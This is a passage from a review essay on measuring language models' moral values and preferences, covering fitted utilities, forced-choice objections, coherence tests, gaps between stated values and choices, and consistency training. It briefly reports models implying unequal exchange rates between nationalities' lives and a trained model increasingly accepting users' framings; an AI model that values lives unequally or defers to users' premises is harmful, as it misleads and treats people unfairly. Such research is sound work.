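where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

The formula predicted larger models' choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled groups of three options produced circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. Their most quoted result is that GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

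The circle rate is not far from the 1.9% in the newer moral test. If circles occurred independently in only 1% of groups, about 30% of sets of 35 groups would still contain at least one. The two studies reach opposite conclusions partly because they use different standards for how consistent answers must be to form a ranking.

### Objections to the forced choice

A prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" can't record that a model has no preference. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers, every model they tested gave many. A utility fitted to forced answers may therefore assign a precise order to outcomes even where the model would have answered neutrally if allowed.

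Mazeika and colleagues had also translated the questions into six languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and rephrased them. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they report high correlations between the utilities from these different versions. These checks are good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing, but they do less to address the worry about forcing a choice, because the rephrased questions still required one. The outcomes also range from receiving $10 to a devastating asteroid impact, so correlations can be high even if the order of similar outcomes changes.

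The exchange rates between lives depend on just such close comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving *N* people from a country as *a* ln *N* + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is

$$\text{rate} = e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$$

When a model's choices hardly respond to the number of people saved, *a* is small, and a slight preference for one country produces a large exchange rate. For example, a gap of 0.46 in *b* gives a rate of 1.6 to 1 when *a* = 1, but 10 to 1 when *a* = 0.2.

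They defend averaging over the two orders by interpreting order effects as indifference, so a model that picks "A" both times counts as having no preference. But as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out, equal probabilities indicate indifference only if the model has no bias towards the first option. A model that picks by position may still have a preference weaker than its bias, like the one for X over Y in the table. A simple test for this bias is to put the same outcome under both labels. Any uneven split must then come from the labels or their position.

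Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object instead that it is easy to fit a utility to a fixed list of choices, and that the harder test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They had a language model write seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and then used the original forced-choice prompt to compare each version with 30 other outcomes.

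A series passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, 59.5% of series passed. The rate ranged from 10.1% for a model without chat training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Larger models did not consistently do better. Reasoning raised the rate in five of the six models tested with and without it, including from 25.3% to 58.2% in GPT-5.4 Nano, but lowered it in GLM-4.5.

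The pass rate is a flawed measure of coherence because a model that always rejects every version of an outcome passes. One small dip is also enough to fail. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its choices changed little between versions, and a statistical test found a significant trend in only 58% of its series. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had a trend in 86% of series but a pass rate of only 25.3%. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. The models mostly prefer better versions to worse ones, but the fine ordering that a utility function implies is much less well supported.

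### Whether stated values predict choices

If a questionnaire captures a model's values, those values should help predict what the model does elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and found that the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities extend beyond the "A" or "B" format, though the questions still tested stated choices rather than actions.

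*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared two measures of ten broad values, including security, achievement and benevolence. (The study is unrelated to Haonan Huang's yes-or-no research.) Ten models and 47 people filled in a standard values questionnaire, then chose among four courses of action, each meant to express a different value, in everyday situations based on Reddit posts. The two measures correlated at only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people.

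Random error in the models' choices is unlikely to explain the low correlation, because different models' choices correlated at 0.99 or higher. Misunderstanding the values is not a good explanation either, because four of the models picked the matching action 88.7% of the time on average when told which value to look for.

The options may be part of the explanation. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote them, and an option that expresses power may often be worse advice about a family quarrel than one that expresses benevolence. The choices would then reflect the quality of the advice as well as the chooser's values. This would also help to explain why the average choices of people and models correlated at 0.99. The size of the gap between questionnaire and choice is also uncertain, because a correlation of 0.32 across ten values has a 95% interval from about −0.39 to 0.79.

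*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models do better work when it is linked to outcomes they prefer. It compared 8,400 pairs of work samples, with one sample in each pair linked to an outcome with high fitted utility for the model and the other to an outcome with low fitted utility. Blind comparisons found no overall advantage for the high-utility samples, although the gaps in utility were substantial. This counts against treating fitted utilities as motives that drive effort. The preferences could still be meaningful, because a model trained to do good work on every task might prefer one outcome and still work equally well for both.

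### Training a model to be consistent

Training a model to give steadier verdicts can improve its consistency score without improving its judgement, as an experiment published in October 2026 shows. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma 4 4B, to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments at a time from an assigned ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then compared them in pairs, in both orders, and the training rewarded the arguments it preferred. If the model's preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

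| Test on new material | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the framing of the user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model became more decisive and less dependent on the order of the options, but it also accepted more of users' assumptions. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses whatever premise is easiest to find, usually the one in the prompt. The rise in accepted framings also appeared when a larger model scored the same replies, at 4.3 percentage points.

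Verdicts may have changed less often after training partly because the model became more decisive. The researchers sampled replies at a temperature of 0.7, so some changes are due to chance. If a model gives its usual verdict 92% of the time, two runs of the same prompt would give different verdicts about 15% of the time, compared with about 6% if it gives its usual verdict 97% of the time. Training could therefore have produced most of the improvement without weakening any preference for a position.

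The consistency also did not extend to another task. When the trained model judged pairs of arguments written by people, reversing their order changed its preference more often than before training (38.5%, up from 29.9%). Putting four worked examples in the prompt, with no training, reduced changed verdicts on the dilemmas to 2.1% but raised accepted framings to 29.0%. These results come from one small model with a single training run per set-up, so larger models might behave differently. They still show that order consistency is not enough to establish validity.

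### How far wording moves people

People's moral judgements also shift with the order of scenarios and the wording of questions, as experiments cited by Wasson and colleagues show, but few would conclude that people have no moral views. When Huang and colleagues repeated five situations later in the same questionnaire with the options rearranged, people gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time. That is a flip rate of about 31%, higher than many reported for models. The tasks differ, though, and a two-hour questionnaire with four options per question probably produces some careless answers.

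A fair comparison tests people and models with the same changes to the wording or layout of a question. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, did this with questions about how offensive a text was and which emotion it expressed. Both groups' answers shifted when the researchers offered a different set of labels. Typing errors and a reversed list of labels affected people less than models. The study used five open models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers chose some of the wordings because they had affected the models most, which biases the comparison in people's favour.

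In the everyday moral dilemmas of Cheung and colleagues, reversing the question changed every model's answers at least twice as much as people's. Human answers are therefore a useful benchmark, but not a standard of correctness. If a rewording changes people's and models' answers equally, both may be responding to a relevant difference or making the same mistake.

### Three interpretations of unstable verdicts

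Some researchers see models' verdicts mostly as products of the prompt. If they are right, little of a verdict should remain after balancing out the effects of format. This fits some cases well, such as Sonnet 4.5's yes-or-no answers and Llama 3.1 70B's self-driving-car choices, where preferences about age and sex were no steadier than guesses. It fits Huang's ratings badly, because in every configuration the ratings of different dilemmas spread across the scale from −1 to +1, while changing the form of the question moved them much less. Models also produce far fewer circular preferences than chance would.

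Another view is that a model has a stable leaning that careful averaging can recover. The match between free text, ratings and balanced yes-or-no answers supports this view, as do the nearly unchanged rankings of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. It is harder to reconcile with cases like the footbridge dilemma, where o3-mini mostly refused under one wording and mostly endorsed pushing the man under another. An average over those prompts would describe neither response and would depend on how many prompts of each kind the researcher included. The evidence is also much stronger for predicting answers in another format than for predicting what a model will do.

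Others argue that a model's judgements should be somewhat sensitive to context, because a good judge responds to details. Wasson and colleagues accept this for differences between their sets of acts, since a model may reasonably rank loyalty differently when the disloyal act is more serious. But the argument doesn't justify a change that follows the order of two sentences, which has no bearing on which act is worse. Researchers also need to state beforehand which changes should alter the verdict, because anyone who decides after seeing the results that a detail was relevant can explain away any inconsistency.

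One experiment could test all three views. Researchers would edit a single set of dilemmas, making some changes that should alter the verdict, some that should not, and some whose relevance is disputed. People would sort the edits into these groups in advance. If verdicts are products of the prompt, irrelevant edits should change them about as much as relevant ones. If the model has a stable leaning, its verdicts should change with the relevant edits and stay mostly the same with the irrelevant ones. The disputed edits would show which details the model treats as reasons, and people could then debate whether it should.
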